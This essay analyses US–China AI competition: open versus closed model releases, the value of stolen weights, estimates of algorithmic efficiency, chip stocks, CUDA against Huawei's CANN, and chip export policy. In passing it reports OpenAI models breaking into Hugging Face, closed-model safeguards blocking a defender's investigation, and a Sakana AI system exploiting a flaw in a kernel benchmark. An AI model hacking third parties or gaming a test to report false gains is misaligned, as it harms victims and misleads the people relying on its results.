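Alibaba has moved furthest from open release. In the spring of 2026 it offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud service, the first time it had kept its best model closed. In November it again withheld the weights of its newest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also keeps its top models closed.

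Other Chinese companies have alternated between closed and open releases or stayed open. Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring but published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek released V4 openly in April, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3 in July. In the first half of the year, the companies' different choices looked like a matter of business strategy. By autumn, security was also affecting release decisions. Tencent removed some offensive cyber skills from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

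The leading American companies had less to change, because they already kept their best models closed. In 2026 they also began to limit who could buy access to the most dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Smaller American open models such as Olmo 3 still exist, but they couldn't yet replace the Chinese open models if Chinese companies stopped releasing them.

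### Do open weights help attackers or defenders?

Attackers like open models because they can modify them and run them on their own computers without being monitored. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' cyber skills, and soon their biological skills, to become good enough to do real harm.

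Defenders need capable models too, and the safeguards on closed ones sometimes block their work. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A filter can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because both submit questions about the same code. An organisation that runs an open model also doesn't have to send its secrets to a supplier or worry that the supplier will cut it off.

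Companies can reduce the risk without giving up open release. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data makes a model less useful to attackers, although someone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no method removes the risk completely.

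The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some protection. Selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview from April, and GLM-5.3, which came close to it on one test, was out by 21 August. Those defenders had more than four months to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone could download a model with similar skill. The lag helps only if defenders act in time, and hospitals and utilities often run old software for years. It also helps much less against biological weapons, because human biology can't be updated like software.

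The case for publishing weights seems strong when others already offer models with similar skills for free, since one more model adds little danger and gives defenders more choice. The case seems much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous skill, because the developer can't undo publication but can still publish later if it waits.

### How quickly a copy loses value

A copied model doesn't get worse, but the leader's newer models and the follower's own models both improve. Suppose a rival steals a model that is *D* points better than its own best, and its own models gain *b* points a year. After *t* years, the stolen model's advantage over the rival's own is:

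advantage = D − b × t

The advantage disappears after *D*/*b* years. This is the forward-looking lag, which scaling01 put at 8.6 to 11 months for Mythos Preview. If a Chinese company had stolen the model on the first day, the copy would have been the best model in China for less than a year, and its advantage would have averaged half its initial size.

A stolen copy also falls behind the leader's newest model, by roughly 7 points on Epoch AI's index after six months at the recent rate of progress. A rival that waits for an open release starts several months behind.

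Restrictions on chips and distillation could make theft more worthwhile, because they make *D* larger and *b* smaller. Tom's Hardware reported that by November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap came from a change in the index that counted against Chinese models. But if the real gap is also growing, the same theft would give China a larger and longer-lasting advantage than it would have in the summer.

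A single theft gives a temporary gain, but a spy with lasting access could take every new model. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A country with such a spy could continue to have models nearly as good as the leader's without training any itself, but it would still be short of chips and would soon fall behind if it lost access.

Some uses of an old model keep their value even when the leader is far ahead. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful as people fix those flaws, but one that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous five years later.

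## Can better software make up for fewer chips?

A country short of chips can try to get more out of each one with better software. This can bring it to a given level of capability several months to several years after the leader reached it. It is much less likely to overtake a leader that has more chips, because the leader can use the same software. It would also struggle to run as many copies of its models as the leader does.

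### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and software in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more operations an older reference method would need for the same result. If a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of 2023, its effective compute is 4 × 10^24 operations in 2023 terms. A rival using the 2023 methods would need four times as many chips to train an equally good model in the same time.

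"Algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes better training data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the effects of model design and data. The designs ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the recent open model OLMo 2. The older dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages recommended by Reddit users, and the newest was a much larger 2025 set, filtered by software that predicts which text will help a model learn. In these small-scale tests, better data accounted for most of the improvement. That helps followers, since anyone can download the public datasets.

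### How fast does efficiency improve?

By the best-known estimate, better software has halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given accuracy about every eight months, a gain of about three times a year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and its 95 percent range is 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that adds up to a 22,000-fold gain. Developers increased the physical compute in their training runs about a millionfold over the same period, so chips contributed more than software did.

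The gain of 22,000 times comes from extending the yearly trend. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. The figure also covers only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead and got about six times a year. They assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

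C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average estimate of k was 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

The weakest part of the estimate is k, which represents how much capability extra compute adds. Measuring it requires several models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, and only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The three families give software gains of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the range is 1 to 50 with statistical error included. A small change in k makes a large difference to the result because, if extra compute adds little capability, software must have produced most of the improvement.

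The highest of the main estimates measures something slightly different, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a Californian institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, and covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average that gives more weight to the lines the author trusted most. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

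This is the rate for catching up, and a follower can use shortcuts such as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The 2025 estimate of six times a year leaves out distilled models, which may be one reason it is lower.

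Estimates based on test scores may also be too high, because developers train their models to do well on the tests. With so few models at each level, a trend line fitted to them can be badly wrong. According to Epoch AI, one such line implied a 30,000-fold gain per year.

Epoch AI's best guess is that AI software becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, it would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for changes in model design alone. Better data could explain part of the gain. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed a lower rate of about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

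### Closing a 26-fold gap

On Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia's chips will provide about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's. If a follower's efficiency grows by a factor of e every year, it makes up for a G-fold shortage of chips after

t = ln G / ln e

years. For a 26-fold gap, the estimates give these times:

| Estimate | Gain a year | Time to close the gap | Time across the range of uncertainty |
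|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 3 years | 2 to 5.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 times | 1.8 years | 10 months to never |
| Epoch AI's best guess | About 10 times | 1.4 years | 10 months to 4.7 years |
| MIRI, for catching up | 16 to 60 times | 10 to 14 months | 7 months to 4.7 years |

These are the times a follower would need to match what the leader can do today. They assume that the leader learns nothing from the same methods and adds no chips, which is obviously unrealistic. Without those assumptions, the gap after *t* years is:

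G(t) = G(0) × [(e_L × c_L) / (e_F × c_F)]^t

The e's are the yearly gains in efficiency and the c's the yearly growth in physical compute, for the leader (L) and the follower (F). Starting from 26, the gap after three years could be almost anything:

| Leader's efficiency | Leader's chips | Follower's efficiency | Follower's chips | Gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 3 times a year | No change | 1 |
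| 3 times a year | No change | 3 times a year | No change | 26 |
| 3 times a year | 2 times a year | 3 times a year | No change | 208 |
| 3 times a year | 2 times a year | 6 times a year | No change | 26 |
| 3 times a year | 2 times a year | 6 times a year | 2 times a year | 3 |

When both sides improve their software equally, the gap in effective compute is the same as the gap in chips. Epoch AI makes this point about companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, which can narrow the gap only through methods that help them more than they help the leaders.

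The follower would find it hard to achieve the promising result in the last row, which requires its efficiency to grow eight times as much as the leader's over three years. Copying can produce that only if the follower's methods start out eight times less efficient than the leader's, which is unlikely because new methods usually spread within months. If the leader's methods are six months ahead and improve threefold a year, they are 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. The gap in effective compute is then 45-fold, and copying everything would reduce it to 26-fold. To reduce it further, the follower has to invent better methods and keep them secret.

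Distillation is the main exception, because it helps the weaker side more. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that distillation could make up for a several-fold gap in compute, but not a tenfold one.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If the effective compute of the best models grows tenfold a year, a model seven months behind has a little over a quarter as much as the leaders, which suggests a much smaller gap than 26-fold. Chinese companies can keep the gap that small by putting many of their chips into a few models, while American companies use a large part of theirs for experiments and for serving customers.

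### Who gains more from efficiency?

Training a program to recognise the images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such savings come from both cheaper chips and better software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these savings. The access effect is that many more people can afford to train the same program. The performance effect is that someone who still spends $1,000 can train a much better one.

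A new capability appears first at the company with the most compute. Later a company with a medium budget can reproduce it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the first company has newer capabilities. This would happen even if everyone's spending stayed the same, and the leaders have also increased theirs faster. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, a small fraction of what GPT-4 cost three years later. The leading companies also now publish less about their methods, so others get the savings from better software later.

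The follower can catch up completely where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now adds almost nothing to that task. Face recognition is close to that point, and a police force with modest chips may lose very little. But in a direct contest such as financial trading, Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to bring large rewards. The same may be true of cyberattack and defence.

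Some methods also work better the more compute a company has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced components of modern language models with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they made a small model about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before the Transformer, which is far less than 22,000 times.

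According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. If two companies with these compute budgets both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the gap between them grows from 30-fold to about 120-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need.

Gundlach and colleagues found only one other change that depended on scale in this way, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. They attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. For very small models, software may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers expect from hardware under Moore's law.

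These results rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The study also stops in 2023 and has no experiments on data or reinforcement learning. Even if the results are right, they apply more to universities and hobbyists than to DeepSeek, whose training runs are already big enough to get most of the benefit from Transformers. Nobody knows how much a company loses by training with 10^24 operations instead of 10^25.

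### DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek is the main example for people who think software can replace chips. In December 2024 the company reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost another $294,000.

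The number of hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses all its parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations at six per token for each parameter in use. To finish in that time, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, which an H800 can do.

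The $5.6 million figure for V3 is the price of renting chips for the training run, and DeepSeek's own report says that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each. Epoch AI thinks many of the claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

DeepSeek used much less compute than its American competitors, though exactly how much less is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Some of the saving came from normal progress. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, any competent developer could by then have trained such a model for a third to a half of the original cost.

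Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware determined computing power during the Cold War, but that AI developers can now get better results from more efficient algorithms and cheaper ways of running models. It credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (training data written by other models) rather than the most advanced chips. It also predicts that small models will become more valuable as people adopt them for particular jobs, so the country that puts AI to use fastest may gain more than the one with the best model.

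DeepSeek's small models support the last point, at least for some jobs. The company distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Parameters in use | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

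The 7-billion-parameter version needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token and scores only slightly lower than R1 on the mathematics test. On the science questions, which require more knowledge, it scores almost a third lower. A country short of chips could use models like this for narrow tasks and save its best chips for harder ones.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence that China can do without good chips, because the H800 it used to train V3 was nearly as good as the H100. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says errors in the 2022 American export rules allowed Nvidia to sell this chip to China. A company training on Huawei's chips would need more of them and have to use less mature software.

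### What fewer chips still prevent

RAND compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many or try out many new ones. In the same way, China can train a few strong models by giving them priority, but that leaves less compute for experiments, other companies and serving users. RAND's forecast that China would match the best American models in 2025 was wrong, but its argument about the other uses of chips doesn't depend on that forecast.

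A shortage of chips limits software itself by restricting experiments. DeepSeek's designers did work hard on efficiency partly because they had to, and Epoch AI notes that a company with few chips may be more willing to take risks because it has less to lose from a failed run. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A company without enough chips for a large test may never find out that the method works. This is one reason to expect the side with more chips to invent more of the important methods. So far it mostly has, as with the Transformer and the first reasoning model.

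Chips also limit the number of AI workers, which are copies of a model that do the work of employees. RAND expects that limit to matter in fields from drug research to logistics. More efficient software lets each chip run more workers, but it does so for both countries.

Better software still matters a good deal if a country needs a certain number of AI agents and isn't trying to match its rival. At the high end of the estimates for a model like DeepSeek's, 50 million agents working seven hours a day would need 1.1 million H800s. Software that ran the model three times as efficiently would cut that to about 370,000. This is the same access effect, applied to using models instead of training them.

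### How many chips does each country have?

Estimates of America's lead over China in total compute range from about 3:1 to about 30:1, mainly because they measure different things.

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. About 2.7 million of the Chinese chips were Nvidia models designed for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million were Huawei's. These totals count slow and fast chips equally. The H20, which made up much of Nvidia's share, does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If the average Chinese chip is a third as fast as the average American one, the ratio of total computing power is about 9 to 1.

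RAND measured capacity instead of chips. In its chart, the United States has 77 percent of the total and China has 12 percent, a ratio of just over 6 to 1, but the ratio in its text is roughly 10 to 1.

CSIS also arrived at a ratio of 30 to 1, by comparing five American AI companies' H100s with the 300 exaflops (a measure of operations per second) that China planned for its national computing network by 2025. That comparison is much less useful, because a government network is only part of China's compute and CSIS suggests that the target may have been meant to mislead. CSIS also counted each H100 at 4 petaflops, its peak speed in the least precise arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic more common in training, the peak is about a quarter of that. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1.

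The ratio of 26 to 1 compares what Nvidia and Huawei make in a year, while the CSIS and RAND totals count the chips each country has accumulated. China's stock includes Nvidia chips it bought legally and Huawei chips made from about 3 million TSMC dies. RAND estimates that those dies provide as much computing power as 1 million H100s, which is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

If China can't import more chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power will gradually approach the ratio of the amounts the two countries add each year. Suppose the United States has 14 units of compute and adds 26 a year, while China has 2 and adds 1. The American advantage is 7 to 1 at the start, about 13 to 1 after one year and about 18 to 1 after three. Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world, so estimates based on its total output overstate how fast the American stock will grow.

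Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, which makes the gap smaller than either measure suggests. A Chinese company may, for example, rent American-owned chips in a Malaysian data centre. Those chips are counted as American by owner and Malaysian by location, but they add to China's training capacity. CSIS left rented foreign chips and smuggled chips out of its total. A government can cut off rented capacity much faster than it can take back chips already in China.

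| Measure | American lead | Time to close it at 3 times a year, if the leader stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3 to 1 | 1 year |
| Total capacity, 2025 (RAND's chart) | 6 to 1 | 1.7 years |
| Total capacity, 2025 (RAND's text) | 10 to 1 | 2.1 years |
| One training run, o1 against R1 (Epoch AI) | 10 to 1 | 2.1 years |
| Output in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei (Epoch AI) | 26 to 1 | 3 years |

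The choice of measure affects how many AI workers a country can run much more than how long it takes to catch up. The largest gap in the table is more than eight times the smallest but takes only two years longer to close, because efficiency gains multiply from year to year. The number of AI workers, however, is proportional to compute. However good the software two countries share, the one with less compute can run only a third as many copies of an equally demanding model if it has a third of its rival's compute, and one twenty-sixth as many if it has one twenty-sixth.

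## When does software give a lasting advantage?

Software gives a lasting advantage when its value depends on something else that rivals can't quickly copy. CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, has kept most AI developers on those chips for almost two decades, although its functions are public. Chip-design software has been about as hard to replace. Both depend on hardware, trained users and years of testing as well as code. But CUDA couldn't protect Nvidia's sales in China once the US and Chinese governments restricted the chips it runs on.

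### Why CUDA has been hard to displace

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Programmers use it to write kernels, small programs that a chip runs on thousands of pieces of data at once. CUDA also includes libraries of kernels that Nvidia has tuned for common jobs, such as multiplying matrices. Most AI developers never write kernels. They describe their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls the CUDA libraries for them.

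Tuning a kernel means fitting it to a particular chip. Suppose a chip has to multiply two matrices, each with n rows and n columns. They are too big for the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the kernel cuts them into square tiles, each b numbers wide. In the simplest method, the chip fetches this many numbers from its main memory:

traffic = 2n³ / b

If n is 8,192 and each number takes two bytes, 64-wide tiles require 34 gigabytes of memory traffic and 128-wide tiles require 17. The programmer therefore wants the largest tile that fits, and that size differs from chip to chip. Huawei's Ascend chips also handle matrix arithmetic and other arithmetic in separate units with their own memories, so a kernel written for Nvidia often needs a new design as well as new commands.

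AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, has shown that imitating CUDA's commands isn't enough to match Nvidia's performance. Since 2016 it has offered a very similar set of commands and a tool that converts CUDA programs to use them. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis compared how fast AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's H100 multiply matrices. The AMD chip's rated speed was 32 percent higher, at 1,307 trillion operations a second against 989 trillion. In the test it reached about 620 trillion and the H100 about 720 trillion, and SemiAnalysis largely blamed AMD's software. AMD has improved its software since then.

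CUDA also benefits from its own popularity. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that developers write for Nvidia's chips because so many are in use, and customers buy the chips because so much code runs on them. Nvidia's chips account for about half of the world's installed AI chips and up to two-thirds of the computing capacity. Nvidia gives CUDA away and makes its money on the chips, with margins of 70 to 80 percent.

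The cost of switching is mostly fixed, so it matters less to a big customer. Suppose a company needs 200 engineers for a year, at $500,000 each, to move its software from Nvidia's chips to chips that are $5,000 cheaper. The move costs $100 million, which the company recovers once it has bought 20,000 chips. A start-up with 500 chips is better off staying with Nvidia. Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips, can easily justify the work.

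### Huawei's alternative

Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN. In August 2025, Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source. It also offers a plug-in that runs ordinary PyTorch code on Ascend chips. Bruegel considers the plug-in just as important, because developers can leave Nvidia without giving up the framework they know. In August 2026, Huawei also published parts of its compiler and a version of Triton, a kernel-writing language that isn't tied to one company's chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026).

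Developer counts may overstate how close Huawei's CANN is to Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei claimed 4 million developers and more than 3,000 software partners in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Nvidia counted about 5.9 million developers in early 2025. Huawei's figure may include people who program its ordinary processors, and a registered developer may never have written a working kernel. Chinese developers still report serious problems using CANN.

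Huawei's own engineers can get good performance out of Ascend chips. In May 2025 they reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of them at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. By comparison, DeepSeek's training run for V3 works out to about 33 percent of the Nvidia H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high, so the 33 percent figure may overstate how efficiently it used Nvidia's chips. However, Huawei designed its model around its own chips, and nobody outside the company has checked the result.

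Companies outside Huawei have found it harder to train models on its Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference.

Inference is easier than training to move to another chip platform, partly because a fault interrupts a few answers instead of a training run on thousands of chips. DeepSeek tuned V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software before releasing it in April 2026, and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei's large Ascend systems could run the model on the day it came out. But Epoch AI describes CANN as far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

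### Is AI making it cheaper to switch?

AI coding tools should be well suited to moving kernels between chips, because a working original already exists and a program can check whether the new version gives the same results.

Models did poorly in the first tests of writing kernels. *KernelBench*, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in February 2025, gave models 250 PyTorch tasks to speed up. The best models wrote a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own in fewer than 20 percent of cases. The tests used Nvidia chips, for which models had plenty of public code to learn from.

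The models have more trouble writing code for Ascend chips because there are few public examples. *AscendCraft*, published in January 2026, found that models asked to write Ascend kernels directly seldom got them right. In the paper's method, a model writes each kernel in a simpler language, then converts it in stages. With this method, 98.1 percent of the kernels compiled, 90.4 percent gave correct results, and 46.2 percent were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard version on the same chip. At those rates, a company that needed 1,000 kernels would still have to repair or speed up more than 500.

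Coding models have improved a good deal since January, so current tools can probably do better. Claims of success still need checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made kernels 10 to 100 times faster, but outside programmers found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test.

Converting kernels also solves only part of the problem. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek's failed run suffered from unstable chips and slow connections between them, which a better kernel wouldn't fix. And Nvidia's engineers can use the same tools to speed up CUDA. AI therefore seems less likely to remove Nvidia's performance lead than to make it easier to switch away from Nvidia.

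### Chip-design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA made about three-quarters of the world's sales of chip-design software in 2024. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is the US-based business of a German company.

A stolen copy of a chip-design program would run, but it would soon be out of date. To check a chip, the program needs files from the factory that describe how transistors behave on its manufacturing process. The software companies work with TSMC for years before a new process goes into production, adjusting their tools as the process changes. A design error found only after manufacture can cost tens of millions of dollars and delay the chip by several months. Customers therefore prefer tools that others have already used to design working chips, and a newcomer can't build that record until a customer risks using its tools.

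The American restriction on sales of chip-design software to China in 2025 lasted about five weeks, too short to show how long Chinese designers could have managed with the software they had. A longer restriction would have hurt companies such as Xiaomi, which has TSMC make its most advanced phone chips. The lead held by Synopsys and Cadence may matter less for AI chips made in China. SMIC changes its process slowly, so Chinese software companies can keep improving their tools for the same class of process while Synopsys and Cadence have to prepare for TSMC's next one.

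### Who profits from an easily copied invention?

Nvidia charges for chips and gives away CUDA, which fits the economist David Teece's argument in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the inventor often loses out and the profit goes to whoever owns the "complementary assets" needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Specialised assets give their owner much more power than assets anyone can rent, especially if the invention and the asset are each of little use without the other, as with CUDA and Nvidia's chips.

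One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which combines X-rays into images of slices through the body. EMI, a British music and electronics company, introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI had little experience providing. Competitors such as General Electric already sold X-ray equipment to hospitals. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

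DeepSeek is in a similar position to EMI. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses were offering V4 within hours of its release, and they could charge for running a model that DeepSeek had paid to train. Chipmakers are better placed than either, because cloud companies and AI developers both need chips. Huawei has said it plans to make its AI money from hardware, so it can afford to give CANN away.

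Anthropic fits Teece's theory less well. It rents much of its computing power from other companies, and rivals can match its models within months, yet its revenue has kept growing. One reason is that it releases better models before rivals match its existing ones. Much of that revenue goes to cloud companies and, through them, to chipmakers, rather than becoming profit. The theory predicts that if Anthropic stopped improving its models, customers would move to whoever could run an equally good model most cheaply.

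### Spreading AI through the economy

Teece's theory is about companies. For a country, the most important complementary asset may be a workforce that knows how to use the invention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, matter more to a country's rise than control of a new industry and its high profits, which is the explanation many historians give. These technologies raise productivity in many industries over several decades, so the country that spreads them most widely gains most, whoever invented them. Spreading them takes large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians, not just a few outstanding scientists.

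Ding supports this with three historical cases. He argues that Britain rose in the first industrial revolution mainly because its mechanics put iron machinery to use in many trades, rather than because it dominated cotton. This would explain why Britain kept its overall lead after losing its monopoly on cotton machinery.

The United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy, although Germany dominated the new chemical industry before the First World War and made almost nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and American factories across many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German industry.

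In the late 1980s Japan had about half the world's chip sales, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Computers spread more widely through American businesses, which had more software engineers to draw on, and Japan never caught up.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright attributed much of America's industrial success to its abundant minerals, and the country also had a huge home market. Japan's growth slowed after its property and share prices collapsed, for reasons that had little to do with computers.

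The theory also describes change over decades. A six-month lead in cyberattack could matter in a crisis even if it had no effect on productivity. AI might also spread faster than electricity did if it can do some of the engineers' work, because a shortage of engineers would then be less of an obstacle. It would still need chips to run on, and China has far fewer of them.

People also disagree about which country the theory favours. Ding judged China to be much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Rhodium Group thinks China is now competing mainly on deployment, partly because export controls limit its computing power. The Chinese government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 percent "penetration" of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague, and they don't measure whether factories get more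 done. But cheap open models give Chinese companies a practical way to try using AI more widely, and American companies also increasingly use them for routine work.

### The case for selling chips to China

A country may gain from having rivals use its technology if users make that technology stronger. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

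Jensen Huang's argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China depends on the popularity of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write code for CUDA, and some of it helps Nvidia's customers elsewhere. If they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they improve CANN, Huawei's equivalent, instead. Huawei gets guaranteed customers at home while its products are still inferior, and may later have products good enough to sell abroad. Nvidia also loses a market that Huang has put at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

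White House advisers have also applied this argument to the rest of the world. Sriram Krishnan summarized it as "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks warned that China was offering poorer countries Huawei chips together with DeepSeek models, and that America would lose those countries if its own products were harder to buy. Michael Kratsios compared AI with 5G mobile networks, for which many countries bought Huawei equipment because the United States had no competing package.

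AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) disputes the comparison with 5G. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, but an Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. Of 103 Chinese models released in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Many Western companies also run Alibaba's Qwen on American chips. Selling more chips could therefore help Chinese developers compete with American ones, who have been short of chips.

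Dean Ball, who drafted the White House order on exporting American AI, warned that the United States could end up subsidising foreign data centres that run Chinese models. He suggested that American developers help build and run those centres. AI Frontiers prefers renting out chips in America or allied countries, because the owner can check who is using them and cut off a customer.

AI Frontiers makes a strong case that selling chips doesn't sell American models, but Huang's main claim is about chips. CUDA makes it hard for developers to leave Nvidia, even if it does nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic. So the dispute over China depends on whether Beijing would let its companies stay dependent on Nvidia. Dario Amodei thinks it wouldn't. He wrote in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry regardless, and that selling it chips only helps it in the meantime.

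The Chinese government's behaviour supports Amodei's view. The US licensed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but the Chinese government restricted purchases and told companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly outside China. But Huang is probably right that US export restrictions have sped up work on CANN. According to Bruegel, neither the open-source version of CANN nor leading models that run on Ascend existed in any meaningful form two years earlier. Both men can be right if China always meant to replace Nvidia and the US restrictions sped it up.

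### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia's share in China has fallen sharply, but the published figures disagree about how far.

| Nvidia's share | Period | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2024 | Bernstein, an investment research firm |
| 55% | 2025 | Unnamed source |
| 34% | First half of 2026 | Unnamed source |
| 0% | October 2025 and May 2026 | Jensen Huang |

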